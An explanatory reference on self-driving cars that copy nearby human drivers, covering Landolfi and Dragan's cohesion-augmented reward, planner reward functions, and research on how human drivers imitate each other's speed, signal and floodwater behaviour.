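# Self-Driving Cars That Follow Other Drivers: Cohesion Rewards and Unsafe Imitation

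## What does it mean for a self-driving car to follow other drivers?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. On most roads, most of the other drivers are still people, and they react to things the software may have missed, such as a closed lane or an approaching siren. One way to use their reactions is to have the car move as nearby human drivers do. Landolfi and Dragan (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*. Two imagined scenes adapted from their paper show where it helps and where it goes wrong.

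In one scene, a self-driving car travels behind three human drivers. Each driver swerves into the next lane and back at the same point on the road to avoid a stalled car, which the self-driving car's cameras have not detected. If the self-driving car ignores the swerves, it hits the stalled car.

In the other scene, the same three drivers are in a lane that turns into a highway exit, and all three take the exit. They do so because their destinations are that way, not because anything is wrong with the road ahead. The self-driving car's fastest route continues straight, so if it follows them, it ends up on the wrong road.

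The two scenes are hard to tell apart from behind for the first second or so, because in both, three cars in a row drift sideways at the same spot.

### Three meanings of "following"

In its oldest sense, following another driver means keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Traffic researchers call this car-following, and *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) traces attempts to model it to the 1950s or earlier. In most of these models, a car responds only to the nearest vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which many ordinary cars use to slow down when the car in front does, already applies the basic principles of car-following. The field was formerly called "follow-the-leader", according to *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (2024).

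Two of the classic models show how little car-following asks for. In Gipps's model, the follower obeys two limits: it never exceeds the speed its driver wants, and it never goes so fast that it could not stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked. Newell's model is simpler still. The follower's path along the road is the path of the vehicle ahead, shifted by a time lag $\tau$ and a distance $d$:

$$x_{\text{follower}}(t+\tau) = x_{\text{ahead}}(t) - d$$

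If the lag is one second and the distance is 8 metres, two cars travelling steadily at 20 metres per second end up 28 metres apart. The $x$ in the formula is only progress along the lane, so Newell's rule resembles copying only in that respect. It doesn't specify which lane to be in or whether to leave the highway.

Pure car-following can even make the stalled-car scene worse. Once the car ahead swings out of the lane, Gipps's second limit no longer applies, because the sensors have not detected another vehicle in front that might brake. Only the desired speed then limits the follower, which may accelerate towards the obstacle.

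Copying is a second and more demanding kind of following, in which the car makes the same choice as another driver, such as a swerve, a speed or an exit. Landolfi and Dragan state the principle as "if everyone else is doing it, then our car should do it too". The vehicle being copied, called the leader, need not be directly ahead, and there may be several leaders at once. A car might also copy only some behaviour, for example by matching the speed of the surrounding traffic but choosing its own lane. Any copying rule must therefore specify which vehicles to copy, in what respect, and when to stop.

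The remaining meaning is inference, in which the car treats what other drivers do as evidence about the road. If a driver swerves, there is probably something in the way, and the car can respond in its own way, perhaps by braking rather than swerving. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes human drivers as constantly negotiating through implicit signals, including the way their cars move.

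Landolfi and Dragan considered inference but decided against it. It requires what they call a hypothesis space, a list of the ways the world might differ from the car's model of it, such as every place where an unseen obstacle could be. They doubted that anyone could make the list long enough. Suppose every car on the road pulls into the right lane because an ambulance is coming. If the software has no entry for "drivers make way for ambulances", it can't infer that explanation however long it observes the other cars, but a car that copies them can pull over without an explanation.

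In the stalled-car scene, copying and inference may well produce the same swerve, but they differ at the exit. A car that infers why other drivers moved can at least account for the possibility that three people wanted to leave the highway, while a car that copies them cannot, because it represents only what they did.

### How a planner chooses what the car does

Copying other drivers would change how a self-driving car picks its actions. The part of its software that picks them is called the planner.

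The planner starts from the state, a short list of numbers describing the situation. In Landolfi and Dragan's simulator, each car's state has four numbers: two position coordinates, direction, and speed. The control is what the planner can set, here steering and acceleration. A model of the car's motion takes a state and a control and computes the state a fraction of a second later. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (Gadgil and Tomar, 2026) sets out a simple version, in which the new position is the old one plus speed times elapsed time, with that distance split between the two coordinates according to where the car points.

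With such a model the planner can try out sequences of controls on paper and compute where each would take the car. It then needs a way to say which result is best. That is the job of the reward function, a numerical score that the planner tries to maximise. The score consists of features, each of them one measured quantity, such as distance from the lane centre. Each feature has a weight that fixes how much it counts. Over a short stretch of future, the reward is

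$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \theta^{\top}\phi(x^t,u^t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(\theta_1\phi_1(x^t,u^t) + \dots + \theta_p\phi_p(x^t,u^t)\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the state at time step $t$, $u^t$ is the control, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_p$ are the features, and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_p$ are their weights. $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Engineers often write the same thing as a cost to minimise, which only flips the sign.

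A toy planner has two features and three time steps. The first feature, $\phi_1$, is the distance from the lane centre in metres, with weight −1. The second, $\phi_2$, equals 1 at any step where the car would overlap an obstacle its sensors have detected, and 0 otherwise, with weight −100. The planner compares two plans as the car approaches the stalled vehicle. In one, the car stays in the lane and reaches the obstacle at the last step. In the other, the car swerves and is 0, then 1.5, then 3 metres off centre.

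| Plan | Reward if the sensors detect the stalled car | Reward if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | −100 | 0 |
| Swerve | −4.5 | −4.5 |

When the sensors work, the planner swerves. When they miss the stalled car, staying in the lane gets a perfect score and the planner drives straight into it. The weights are the same in both columns and the arithmetic is correct in both. Only the input differs. (A working planner would replace the all-or-nothing $\phi_2$ with a penalty that rises smoothly as the car gets close, because planners like Landolfi and Dragan's improve a plan by following the slope of the reward, and a step has no useful slope.)

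Planners of this type find the best sequence of controls they can, carry out only the first one, then measure the new state and plan again, a method called model predictive control. A planner looking three seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second would work out about thirty controls, use one and discard the rest. Replanning this often lets the car respond quickly. If another car cuts in front half a second later, the next plan will take it into account. Gadgil and Tomar point out that the method depends on an accurate model of the vehicle, that it takes heavy computation, and that the search can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one.

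Rewards with more terms are similar. Landolfi and Dragan include features for collisions with other cars, holding a lane, staying within the road boundaries, and the size of the control inputs. A five-term reward in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) includes penalties for straying from the lane centre, colliding, and exceeding the speed limit. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that the weighted sum remains the usual choice, though some of the newer systems they cover use a learned model to score possible trajectories instead.

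If avoiding a collision is just another term in the sum that scores a plan, a large enough term elsewhere can outweigh it. Engineers can instead impose constraints, which are limits the plan must respect whatever its score. A term that rewards copying, such as the one in Landolfi and Dragan's cohesion-augmented reward, is added to the sum and weighed against the other terms.

Not every self-driving car works this way. Gadgil and Tomar note that the control methods of commercial cars are poorly documented, and some developers have moved to end-to-end systems, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving commands. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, describe such networks as hard to verify or interpret, whereas with model predictive control an engineer can trace a failure to the constraints, the cost function or the targets. Similarly,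 anyone can check whether a planner's explicit reward includes a term for matching other drivers, but an end-to-end network could learn to match them without such a term.

### Where the weights come from

The weights −1 and −100 in the toy example were guesses, and real weights are hard to guess well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, uses driving as its example of a task whose trade-offs are difficult to write down. Nobody knows offhand how many metres off centre a slightly smoother ride is worth, but most people can demonstrate the trade-off by driving.

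Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward and finds behaviour. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a version that adjusts the reward's weights to make the trajectories humans drove as likely as possible. One trajectory is rarely enough to determine the weights. In the toy example, a single swerve around the stalled car shows only that the driver counts hitting it as more than 4.5 times as bad as being one metre off centre for one step, so the ratio could be 5 or 5,000. More examples narrow the range, and the weights don't have to be exact. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method drives nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never finds the expert's true reward.

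A few demonstrations can be enough for a narrow task. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, used a handful to set the trade-offs for a robotic car in a parking lot. Learning from demonstrations looks less promising for driving in general. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) lists three drawbacks of inverse reinforcement learning: it needs a lot of good data, generalises poorly and is hard to explain. The last criticism seems unfair when the learned reward is a weighted sum, because anyone can read the weights.

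Landolfi and Dragan also set their weights by inverse reinforcement learning, using examples of people driving in a simulator, so their car had already learned from humans before it copied anyone. But this method learns people's general sense of what matters in advance, and it cannot add a feature that the designers left out. If no feature concerns ambulances, the car cannot learn a weight for them, no matter how many drivers in the recordings pulled over for one.

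### The case for copying, and the case against

The case for copying other drivers starts from this gap. A planner can have sensible weights and compute its plan correctly, yet still drive into a stalled car because the car has misperceived the scene. The car can also see everything but not know the local rule. Landolfi and Dragan give the example of a construction zone where drivers are supposed to straddle the lane markings, which a car with a lane-centre feature will treat as a mistake. They argue that human drivers mostly handle such situations easily and pick up a new city's unwritten rules fairly quickly when they move there.

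The argument is attractive because copying does not require a diagnosis. As long as the surrounding humans are driving correctly, the engineers need not know whether the camera failed, the map was out of date, or nobody had thought of ice. There is some reason to expect the humans to be right, since they see with their own eyes and from different positions. The driver three cars ahead, for example, has a clear view of a stretch of road that the vehicles in between hide from the self-driving car. Engineers call this blocked view an occlusion. The argument is weaker when everyone has the same problem, such as fog, which makes it hard for both cameras and people to see.

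A methodological objection to a copying term is that it rewards the car for resembling nearby traffic, which is not in itself an outcome passengers want. Against this, Li and colleagues repeat the old advice that reward designers should measure the outcomes they want and leave open how the car reaches them. They describe how a bonus for staying near the lane centre, combined with the safety terms, can produce a car that trails a slow vehicle indefinitely. The best defence of a copying term is that it stands in for outcomes the car cannot measure, and the car would not need it if it could see the stalled vehicle.

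A stand-in is only as good as the drivers behind it, though, and they may be wrong. If all the traffic is going 20 miles per hour over the limit, a car that matches it is speeding. (Landolfi and Dragan count keeping up with fast traffic among the advantages of copying, which not everybody will accept.)

The other drivers may also be right only for themselves, as the three who took the exit were. Landolfi and Dragan concede that it is fairly common for several cars ahead in a lane to do the same thing when your own car should do something else. An action can also stop being right within seconds. For example, three drivers might pull out one after another to pass a parked truck, each using the same gap in the oncoming traffic. The third driver judged the gap correctly, but it has closed by the time a fourth car arrives two seconds later.

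How much this matters depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a false alarm means a wrong exit and a missed warning means a crash, then copying could be worthwhile even if most agreement among drivers is coincidence. But this holds only when the copied action is itself harmless. Behind the parked truck, copying risks a head-on collision to avoid a wait of a few seconds.

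## How far do human drivers copy the vehicles around them?

Copying human drivers makes most sense if each driver has judged the road independently. If they also copy one another, three drivers doing the same thing may reflect only one driver's judgment. Much of the research on this copying concerns speed, which is easy to measure and which drivers adjust all the time.

### Speeding as a contagion

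Attitudes to speeding, beliefs about its consequences and policing only partly explain who speeds. Connolly and Åberg (1993), in *Some contagion models of speeding*, proposed that drivers also compare their own speed with that of the cars near them. They built several simple models of what happens when all drivers do this at once. Speeding can then reinforce itself, because when one driver speeds up, the next has a faster car to compare with.

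An illustration with made-up numbers (it is not one of their equations) shows how large the amplification can get. Let $s$ be the share of drivers who speed, and suppose

$$s = a + b\,s$$

where $a$ is the share who would speed even if nobody else did, and $b$ is the strength of copying. Solving for $s$ gives $s = a/(1-b)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, half of all drivers speed, although only a fifth would do so on a road where everyone else kept to the limit.

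If the police step up their patrols and $a$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the direct effect is to cut the share of drivers who speed by 10 percentage points. That leaves fewer fast cars to copy, which removes another 6 points, then 3.6, and so on, until the share settles at 25%. The total drop is 25 points, two and a half times the direct effect. If $a$ instead rises from 0.2 to 0.3, three quarters of the traffic ends up speeding.

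Connolly and Åberg also collected data, which they called preliminary. In these data, as Wrapson and Harré report in *Reductions in driver speed using posted feedback of speeding information*, cars in free-flowing traffic tended to travel at about the same speed as the car ahead. A driver behind a slow car may be stuck there, but nothing forces a driver to keep up with a fast car, so Connolly and Åberg took the match as a sign that drivers compare speeds.

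Drivers' own preferences could also explain why some pairs travel fast. A driver who ignores a fast leader soon falls too far behind to be following it, so the pairs still close together at high speed will mostly be ones in which both drivers like to go fast, whether or not either has influenced the other.

Drivers also misjudge how fast others drive. Wrapson and Harré cite a 1997 study by Åberg and others in which drivers overestimated the speed of other cars by 8 to 10 km/h on average. They also cite a New Zealand study in which 90% of drivers claimed to drive more slowly than the average driver in a 50 km/h zone.

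If people copy what they believe others are doing, this error gets into the traffic. Suppose every driver would like to do 50 km/h, but settles halfway between that and the apparent speed of everyone else, which they all overestimate by 8 km/h. The only speed $v$ at which nobody wants to change is given by

$$v = 0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times (v + 8)$$

which comes to 58 km/h. All the drivers are now 8 km/h over their own preferred speed. Each believes that the rest are doing 66 and that he or she is the slow one. (These numbers are invented as well, but they fit oddly well with the 90%.)

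Arthur (2011) later looked for the different kinds of driver that contagion implies, in *Examining traffic flow and speed data*. If some people always speed, some never do, and others go along with the traffic, the first two groups should stay about the same size while the third shifts. Arthur recorded vehicles in the United Arab Emirates for eight days with a standard traffic counter, then used cluster analysis, which statistically sorts observations into groups of similar ones. The numbers in a fast group and a slower group stayed relatively stable, and two groups in between showed signs of imitation.

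Arthur presented this as support for contagion but acknowledged that other explanations could partly account for it. One obvious possibility is that different people were on the road. A traffic counter records vehicles but does not track individual drivers from day to day. If a middle group grows at eight in the morning, the same people may have sped up to match the traffic, or commuters may have replaced delivery vans.

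### Why similar behaviour does not prove copying

Drivers on the same stretch of road face the same bends, surface, weather and police, so they may act alike without copying each other. If ten drivers in a row slow down at the same place, they may have copied the first one, or each may have slowed for a speed camera. The three drivers who swerved around a stalled car in the opening example would look like imitators to anyone who hadn't seen the car, even if each driver had seen it.

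Questionnaires have a similar problem. *Why do drivers exceed speed limits* used answers from about 1,000 drivers in each of 23 European countries. On motorways, main roads, country roads and built-up roads, people who admitted to exceeding the limit were more likely to believe that others exceeded it. They may be copying other drivers, but they also have a motive to believe that everyone speeds. And where the limit is unreasonably low, they and other drivers could all be exceeding it without copying each other.

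To separate copying from a shared cause, a researcher has to change what the other cars do while keeping everything else the same. This is easy in a driving simulator, where the researcher controls all the traffic, but much harder on a real road.

Wrapson and Harré partly addressed this question by changing what drivers believed about other drivers. They put up a sign beside a busy 50 km/h road near Auckland. The sign first displayed the average speed of drivers at that spot, then warned drivers that their speed was being measured, and finally did both. Drivers going the other way could not read the sign, so they served as a comparison group on the same road in the same weather. The table gives the share of drivers travelling at 61 to 70 km/h.

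| | Before the sign | Average speed | Warning of measurement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who could read the sign | 8.69% | 7.49% | 6.99% | 7.35% |
| Drivers going the other way | 13.70% | 13.88% | 14.51% | 13.35% |

With the average-speed message, the number of drivers in this band fell by about 140 a day, from roughly 1,000, with no such fall on the other side. The sign therefore probably slowed people down. It is less clear that they were conforming to other drivers, because the warning worked at least as well, and drivers who see an average speed displayed also learn that someone is measuring it. The warning sign also had a "50" on it by mistake, which the researchers assumed drivers would read as the speed limit.

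Simulator experiments by Groeger and Chapman in 1997, which Wrapson and Harré describe, separate the two motives better. Signs showing other drivers' speeds reduced speeding only when most of the cars around the participant matched the sign. When the traffic did not match the sign, drivers followed the traffic. They also did not become more law-abiding in other respects, as they might have if the sign had made them nervous about the police.

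A cleaner road experiment would give only some drivers a reason to slow down. For example, researchers could send a warning to the navigation screens of one car in five, chosen at random, and measure the speed of the other four. They would have to exclude any car blocked by a slower one. If the remaining unwarned drivers still slowed down, they must have been reacting to the warned drivers, because the road, the weather and the police were the same for everyone.

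### Copying at traffic lights

Yellow lights are a good place to look for copying because drivers have a second or two to decide and either choice can be reasonable. *Automatic Imitation of Risky Behavior (2012)* tested this in a simulator in China. As participants approached a yellow light, another car, which the researchers controlled, either went through or stopped. 65% of participants went through when the other car did, even though they were 30 metres behind it, compared with 25% when it stopped.

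This is the clearest laboratory evidence of copying among drivers. The light and the road were the same for both groups, so a shared cause can't easily explain a gap of 40 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a bad example making people bolder and how much from a good one making them more careful. Both novices and experienced drivers imitated the other car, and they were rarely aware of it.

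The same researchers found that people copied following distances, measured as time headway, the number of seconds between one car passing a point and the next car passing it. Participants copied both safe and risky gaps at low speed, but tended to copy only the safe ones at high speed.

*I'll Show You the Way* (McNabb, Kuzel and Gray, 2017) summarises a related simulator experiment that Palat and Delhomme ran in 2016. When other vehicles ran yellow lights, participants took more risks approaching the lights, going through them and setting off from a stop than they did on an otherwise empty road. This comparison makes the result harder to interpret, because traffic that obeyed every light might also have made people hurry. The Chinese experiment avoids this problem because another car was present in both conditions.

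American results are much less striking. In the Federal Highway Administration's *VASTO* (2015), a simulator study of yellow lights, a second car sometimes drove beside the participant in the left lane, stopping at some lights and going through others. The researchers sorted drivers into four groups, by the speed of the road and whether they were in a hurry, and estimated how much each cue contributed to the outside information that drivers used. In three of the groups, the other car's choice had a standardised weight of 0.018 to 0.055, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for a pedestrian countdown signal. In the fourth group, none of the outside cues had any effect.

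It's hard to say why the two studies disagree so much, and their measures are not directly comparable. Drivers may copy less when they have better information, such as a countdown showing how long the light will last, because a neighbour's decision to go is only a guess about that. The other car's position may matter too, since a car alongside is harder to watch than one ahead. The Federal Highway Administration asked its participants afterwards whether the other car had influenced them, but asking is unlikely to settle the question, because if the Chinese result is right, many drivers wouldn't know.

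Drivers in Federal Highway Administration focus groups about red lights described watching both the signal and the car in front. This isn't necessarily copying, since a driver who plans to go through on yellow needs to know whether the car ahead is about to brake.

Seeing others run a red light may also lead drivers to do the same out of frustration rather than imitation. In *Quantifying Aggressive Driving Behavior at Signalized Intersections Using a Driving Simulator*, Danaf, Abou-Zeid and Kaysi exposed drivers to three annoying events: the green light ended before they reached it, cross traffic blocked the junction during their green light, or other vehicles ran a red light. All three encouraged participants to run red lights, and aggressive driving increased with the number of such events. Frustration explains all three results, including the third, which imitation could also explain.

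The presence of others can also make people more cautious. *Social Influence and Different Types of Red Light Behaviors among Cyclists* reports that 62.9% of cyclists who arrived at a red light rode through it, but cyclists made fewer of the riskiest crossings when more riders were already waiting. Those who followed another rider through tended to cross opportunistically. The results may not apply to drivers, because cyclists waiting side by side can see one another's faces.

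### When the leader does nothing wrong

Following another car can be dangerous even when its driver is careful. McNabb and colleagues asked 16 university students to drive through a simulated city twice, once with spoken directions from a navigation system and once behind a car they were asked to imagine belonged to a friend who knew the way. The friend's car obeyed every traffic law. At one right turn, a pedestrian stepped into the crossing after the friend's car had gone through.

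44% of the participants waited for the pedestrian when using the navigation system, but none did when following the friend. Their average speed through the turn was also higher behind the friend, at 21.7 miles per hour compared with 13.2 with the navigation system. Every participant went ahead at a yellow light and at a turn across oncoming traffic in both conditions, so those two events could not show a difference in the decision to go.

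McNabb and colleagues attribute this to the fear of getting lost. They argue that it was not contagion, because the participants never saw the friend do anything risky. This seems right, although the sample of 16 students is small and the simulator put no real pedestrians at risk. The safe moment had passed by the time the followers arrived, as with the gap in traffic beside the parked truck.

### Fog and automated convoys

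In fog, other cars are among the few things a driver can see. *Effect of Imitation Phenomenon on Two-Lane Traffic Safety in Fog Weather* (Tan, Gong and Qin, 2019) reports a simulator experiment in which people drove at whatever speed felt comfortable on a two-lane motorway. The neighbouring lane was empty for one group, had traffic at 20 km/h for a second, and at 60 km/h for a third. In fog, people drove more slowly beside the slow traffic than beside an empty lane, and faster beside the fast traffic. Visibility was no better for the faster drivers, so the cars beside them were the only obvious reason to speed up.

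In interviews, experienced drivers said that driving alone in fog is difficult, and some choose to drive alongside another vehicle because it makes them less anxious. This reason for copying has little to do with learning about the road.

Tan and colleagues then added copying to a mathematical model of traffic. Each car's acceleration gets an extra term,

$$\eta \times (\text{average speed of cars ahead in the next lane} - \text{own speed})$$

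where $\eta$ sets the strength of imitation. If $\eta$ is 0.2 per second and the neighbours are going 5 metres per second faster, the term adds 1 metre per second squared, a noticeable push on the accelerator. The researchers simulated a vehicle stopping dead in traffic moving at 40 km/h. Without imitation, three of the cars behind it crashed. With $\eta$ at 0.2, only two did.

One modelling study concludes that imitation can make driving in fog safer, but its equations assume how drivers copy, and the test used no road data. The benefit also depends on the speed of neighbouring traffic. In the same model, faster traffic in the next lane made speeds and gaps fluctuate more. A person who speeds up beside 60 km/h traffic in thick fog has less time to react to whatever is in their own lane.

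Drivers also copy automated vehicles. Engineers have proposed platoons, convoys of electronically linked vehicles that travel very close together. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) had 30 people follow a car on a simulated motorway beside platoons whose vehicles were either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds apart (9 or 42 metres at 30 metres per second). Beside the tighter platoons, people followed their own lead car more closely and spent more time within a second of it. The effect did not persist into the next drive.

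Vehicles in a platoon can keep 9 metres apart because electronics coordinate their braking. A human driver beside them sees only the gap, which is a bad one to copy because the driver still has to notice brake lights and move a foot to the brake pedal.

People seem to resist copying to some extent. *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle* (Gouy, Diels and colleagues, 2013), an earlier experiment with 42 drivers, also measured the shortest headway that each person felt safe with. Beside a platoon at 0.3 seconds, drivers came very close to that minimum but did not go below it. So they used up their margin without changing their idea of what was safe. In *Effects of assignments of dedicated automated vehicle lanes* (2022), 36 drivers similarly followed less safely beside platoons with 4 metres between vehicles than beside those with 10 or 18.

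### Following others into floodwater

Studies that measure how drivers follow other cars over railway crossings are hard to find. There is more research on driving through floodwater, mostly from Australia and mostly based on what drivers remember. Peden, Gissing and Hamilton quote a driver who saw road-closed signs and thought about turning round. The driver was worried about being late for work, then saw four-wheel-drives coming the other way and concluded, "okay I can do this".

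The inference had some basis, since those vehicles had just come through the water and were direct evidence about its depth. But a four-wheel-drive usually sits higher than an ordinary car. Oncoming traffic is also a biased sample, because it leaves out anyone who turned back or was swept off the road on the far side.

The same bias may affect the larger surveys. Drivers in one study described on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, recalled seeing about 64% of other vehicles drive through floodwater and only 2% turn round. In a survey of 2,184 people by the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, 90.7% of those who had driven into floodwater reported no bad consequences. These surveys could not include people who drowned, and drivers who learned from one safe crossing to expect another may be wrong the next time.

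*Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods (2016)* reports from direct observation that 84% of drivers at one monitored site ignored closure signs and entered the floodwater. That figure alone can't show that drivers copied each other, because they all faced the same water and the same lack of a convenient detour, and each might have decided to cross without looking at anyone else. A test for copying would compare drivers who arrived just after another car had crossed with drivers who arrived just after one had turned back.

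### Copying to learn something, and copying to fit in

The flood research helps separate two reasons for copying. Royal Life Saving's *Deciding to Drive Through Floodwater* lists pressure from other drivers to go through and seeing other motorists get through as different influences on people who drove in. Seeing a car get through gives a driver some information about the water. Hooting from the driver behind gives no such information, so someone who goes in because of it may still believe that the road is impassable.

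The two motives should show up under different conditions. Drivers who copy for information should do it most when the view is poor and the leader probably has better information, and should stop once they can see the road clearly. Drivers who copy to avoid disapproval should do it most when others are watching, particularly from behind, and may continue even when certain that they are wrong. The experiments on yellow lights and platoons weren't set up to test this. Drivers who don't notice that they are copying may not be acting deliberately on either motive.

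Fear of disapproval seems to affect how fast people drive. McNabb and colleagues note earlier findings that drivers worry about others thinking them too slow. American drivers describe similar pressure in *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety based on eight focus groups with 58 drivers and a nationally representative survey of more than 16,000. Many participants saw driving slower than surrounding traffic as a problem. When they didn't know the speed limit, they judged whether someone was speeding largely by whether that driver kept pace with traffic and seemed in control of the car.

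In the survey, 49% agreed that going with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the speed limit. Coordination could be a third reason for copying. If every other car is doing 70, a driver doing 55 forces people to brake and change lanes, and matching their speed may avoid some conflicts even if 70 is too fast for the road. The safety claim could also be an excuse, since Steinbach and colleagues list it among the ways drivers justify speeding, along with blaming the traffic or other drivers.

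The survey measures what people think, so the 49% is not an estimate of how many copy. Steinbach and colleagues sorted drivers into five types by attitude. The largest group, at 26%, generally kept to the limit but wanted experienced drivers to be free to adjust to traffic. Another 23% saw speeding as routine and mostly harmless, while 21% saw obeying the limit as part of being a responsible driver. Drivers in this 21% might well hold their speed while the cars around them gradually speed up, much like the stable slower group in the Emirates.

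The difference between these motives matters a great deal for a self-driving car. A driver who swerves after seeing the car ahead swerve is passing on second-hand information about the road. But if a driver speeds up because someone is tailgating them, a self-driving car that copies them will go faster for no reason to do with the road.

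## How does the cohesion-augmented reward work, and how has it been tested?

Landolfi and Dragan presented their method at a robotics conference in Madrid in October 2018. Their program measures how nearby cars move and how closely those movements agree, then lowers the score of any plan in which the self-driving car moves differently. It does not account for the drivers' reasons. The method requires rules for what to copy, whom to copy, when to copy and how.

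### What to copy and whom

The program computes social features from another car's states at two consecutive time steps. These features measure how far the car travelled between the two steps, how much of that movement was forwards or sideways, and how much it turned.

Some of these features ignore speed. Suppose one car moves 2 metres forwards and 0.2 metres sideways in one step, while a slower car moves 1 metre forwards and 0.1 metres sideways. Both cars move in the same direction, so the two movements become identical once the program divides each by its length. The self-driving car can then copy a swerve from drivers travelling at different speeds.

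The features describe only movement. A driver who switches on the hazard lights or points at something in the road adds nothing to them.

To decide whom to copy, Landolfi and Dragan sort the observed movements into groups. In their simulations they used these three:

- movements that other cars made, at any time, at the spot where the self-driving car is now
- movements that cars in the self-driving car's lane are making now
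- movements that all nearby cars on the road are making now

The stalled-car scene needs the group based on position. Three drivers swerve at the same place but one after another, so at any given moment the driver in front may be back in the lane while the next is out to the side and the last is only starting to turn. Their movements match only when the program compares what each driver did at the same spot, so it must keep a record of where the cars have been.

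When an ambulance approaches, cars in many places move to the right at about the same time. The program can then detect this shared behavior by comparing what all nearby drivers are doing at that moment.

### When to copy and how

For each feature in each group, the program computes the mean and the sample variance. The sample variance is the sum of the squared differences between each car's value and the mean, divided by one less than the number of observations. A low variance means that the drivers agree. The pressure to copy grows smoothly as the variance falls, with no cut-off below which copying starts.

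Making the car simply adopt the mean wouldn't work, as Landolfi and Dragan point out, because a feature covers only one aspect of driving. A car that matches its neighbours' speed still has to avoid collisions and reach its own destination. They therefore keep the ordinary reward and subtract a penalty for differing from the other drivers:

$$R_c = R - \beta\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\sigma_{i,j}^{2}}\,d\big(\psi_i(x^0,x^1),\,\mu_{i,j}\big)$$

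Here $R$ is the original reward, the planner's usual weighted sum of features, and everything after the minus sign is the cohesion penalty. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R_c$ | the cohesion-augmented reward, which the planner maximises |
| $k$, $M$ | the number of social features and the number of groups |
| $\psi_i(x^0,x^1)$ | the value of social feature $i$ for the self-driving car itself, between its current state $x^0$ and its next planned state $x^1$ |
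| $\mu_{i,j}$ | the mean of feature $i$ among the cars in group $j$ |
| $\sigma_{i,j}^2$ | the sample variance of feature $i$ in group $j$ |
| $d$ | a measure of the distance between two values |
| $\beta$ | the weight of the whole penalty against the original reward |

The penalty uses only $x^0$ and $x^1$, so it scores only the first step of the plan. Model predictive control carries out only that step before planning again, so the penalty still applies to every step the car takes. The car matches other drivers' swerves one step at a time, by comparing itself at each spot with what they did there, without planning a complete swerve to match them. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to prepare. Even if the car has watched three drivers swerve 50 metres ahead, the position group doesn't affect its driving until it gets there.

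(Anyone reproducing the method has to settle a detail here. In the simplest simulators, a car's movement during a step depends on its speed and direction at the start of that step, so braking or steering changes its position only in the following one. The first control then has no effect on the distance between $x^0$ and $x^1$, and a penalty on that distance would do nothing. In Landolfi and Dragan's simulations the car did speed up to match the distances that others covered, so their program presumably calculates the step in some other way.)

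They set $\beta$ to 1, partly for simplicity and partly to produce visible changes in the car's path. At this value, the penalty dominates the original reward whenever other drivers agree strongly.

### A worked example

This example uses one feature, sideways displacement, and one group of three cars. The program divides each displacement by the largest expected displacement, so a value of 1 would be an extreme movement. The paper leaves the choice of $d$ open, and the example uses squared distance.

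| | Drivers agree | Drivers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shifts of the three cars | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.083 |
| Sample variance | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| Penalty for going straight | 225 | 0.17 |

When the drivers agree, going straight differs from the mean by 0.30, so the penalty is $0.30^2/0.0004 = 225$. When they disagree, the first driver still makes the same movement, but the mean is closer to zero and the variance is about a hundred times as large, so the penalty almost vanishes.

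With squared distance, the penalty is the square of how many standard deviations the car is from the mean. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.02 when the drivers agree. Going straight is 15 standard deviations from the mean, so its penalty is 225. A car that shifted by 0.28 would be only one standard deviation away and would have a penalty of 1.

The toy planner from the start of this reference shows what such a penalty can do. With the stalled car undetected, staying in the lane scored 0 and swerving scored −4.5. If the other drivers agree, staying in the lane now scores −225. A swerve that matches theirs still scores −4.5 and wins easily. If they disagree, staying in the lane scores −0.17 and remains the better plan. (225 is also more than the 100 points that the toy planner deducts for a collision, which becomes a serious problem if the drivers are wrong.)

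In practice a planner can choose something between these two plans. Suppose the original reward deducts $w s^2$ for a sideways shift of $s$. The shift with the best total score is then

$$s^* = \mu \times \frac{\beta/\sigma^2}{w + \beta/\sigma^2}$$

With $w = 100$, the car shifts by 0.288 when the drivers agree, which is 96% of their average swerve, but by only 0.016 when they disagree. So the formula makes the car compromise between its own preference and the group's behaviour, and the car follows the group more closely when the drivers agree more.

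The same averaging happens when two groups differ. Suppose the drivers who passed this spot shifted by 0.30 with a variance of 0.0004, while the cars now nearby are going straight with a variance of 0.0016. The sum of the two penalties is lowest at a shift of 0.24. Averaging is usually harmless for speed, but a car that swerves only four-fifths as far as earlier drivers did to avoid an obstacle could still hit it.

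The choice of $d$ also affects the penalties. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the penalties for going straight would be 750 and about 2. The units would also no longer cancel, so measuring a displacement in centimetres instead of metres would change how strongly the car copies it. Landolfi and Dragan warn that the features need careful scaling, since otherwise the program would compare a variance in radians with one in metres.

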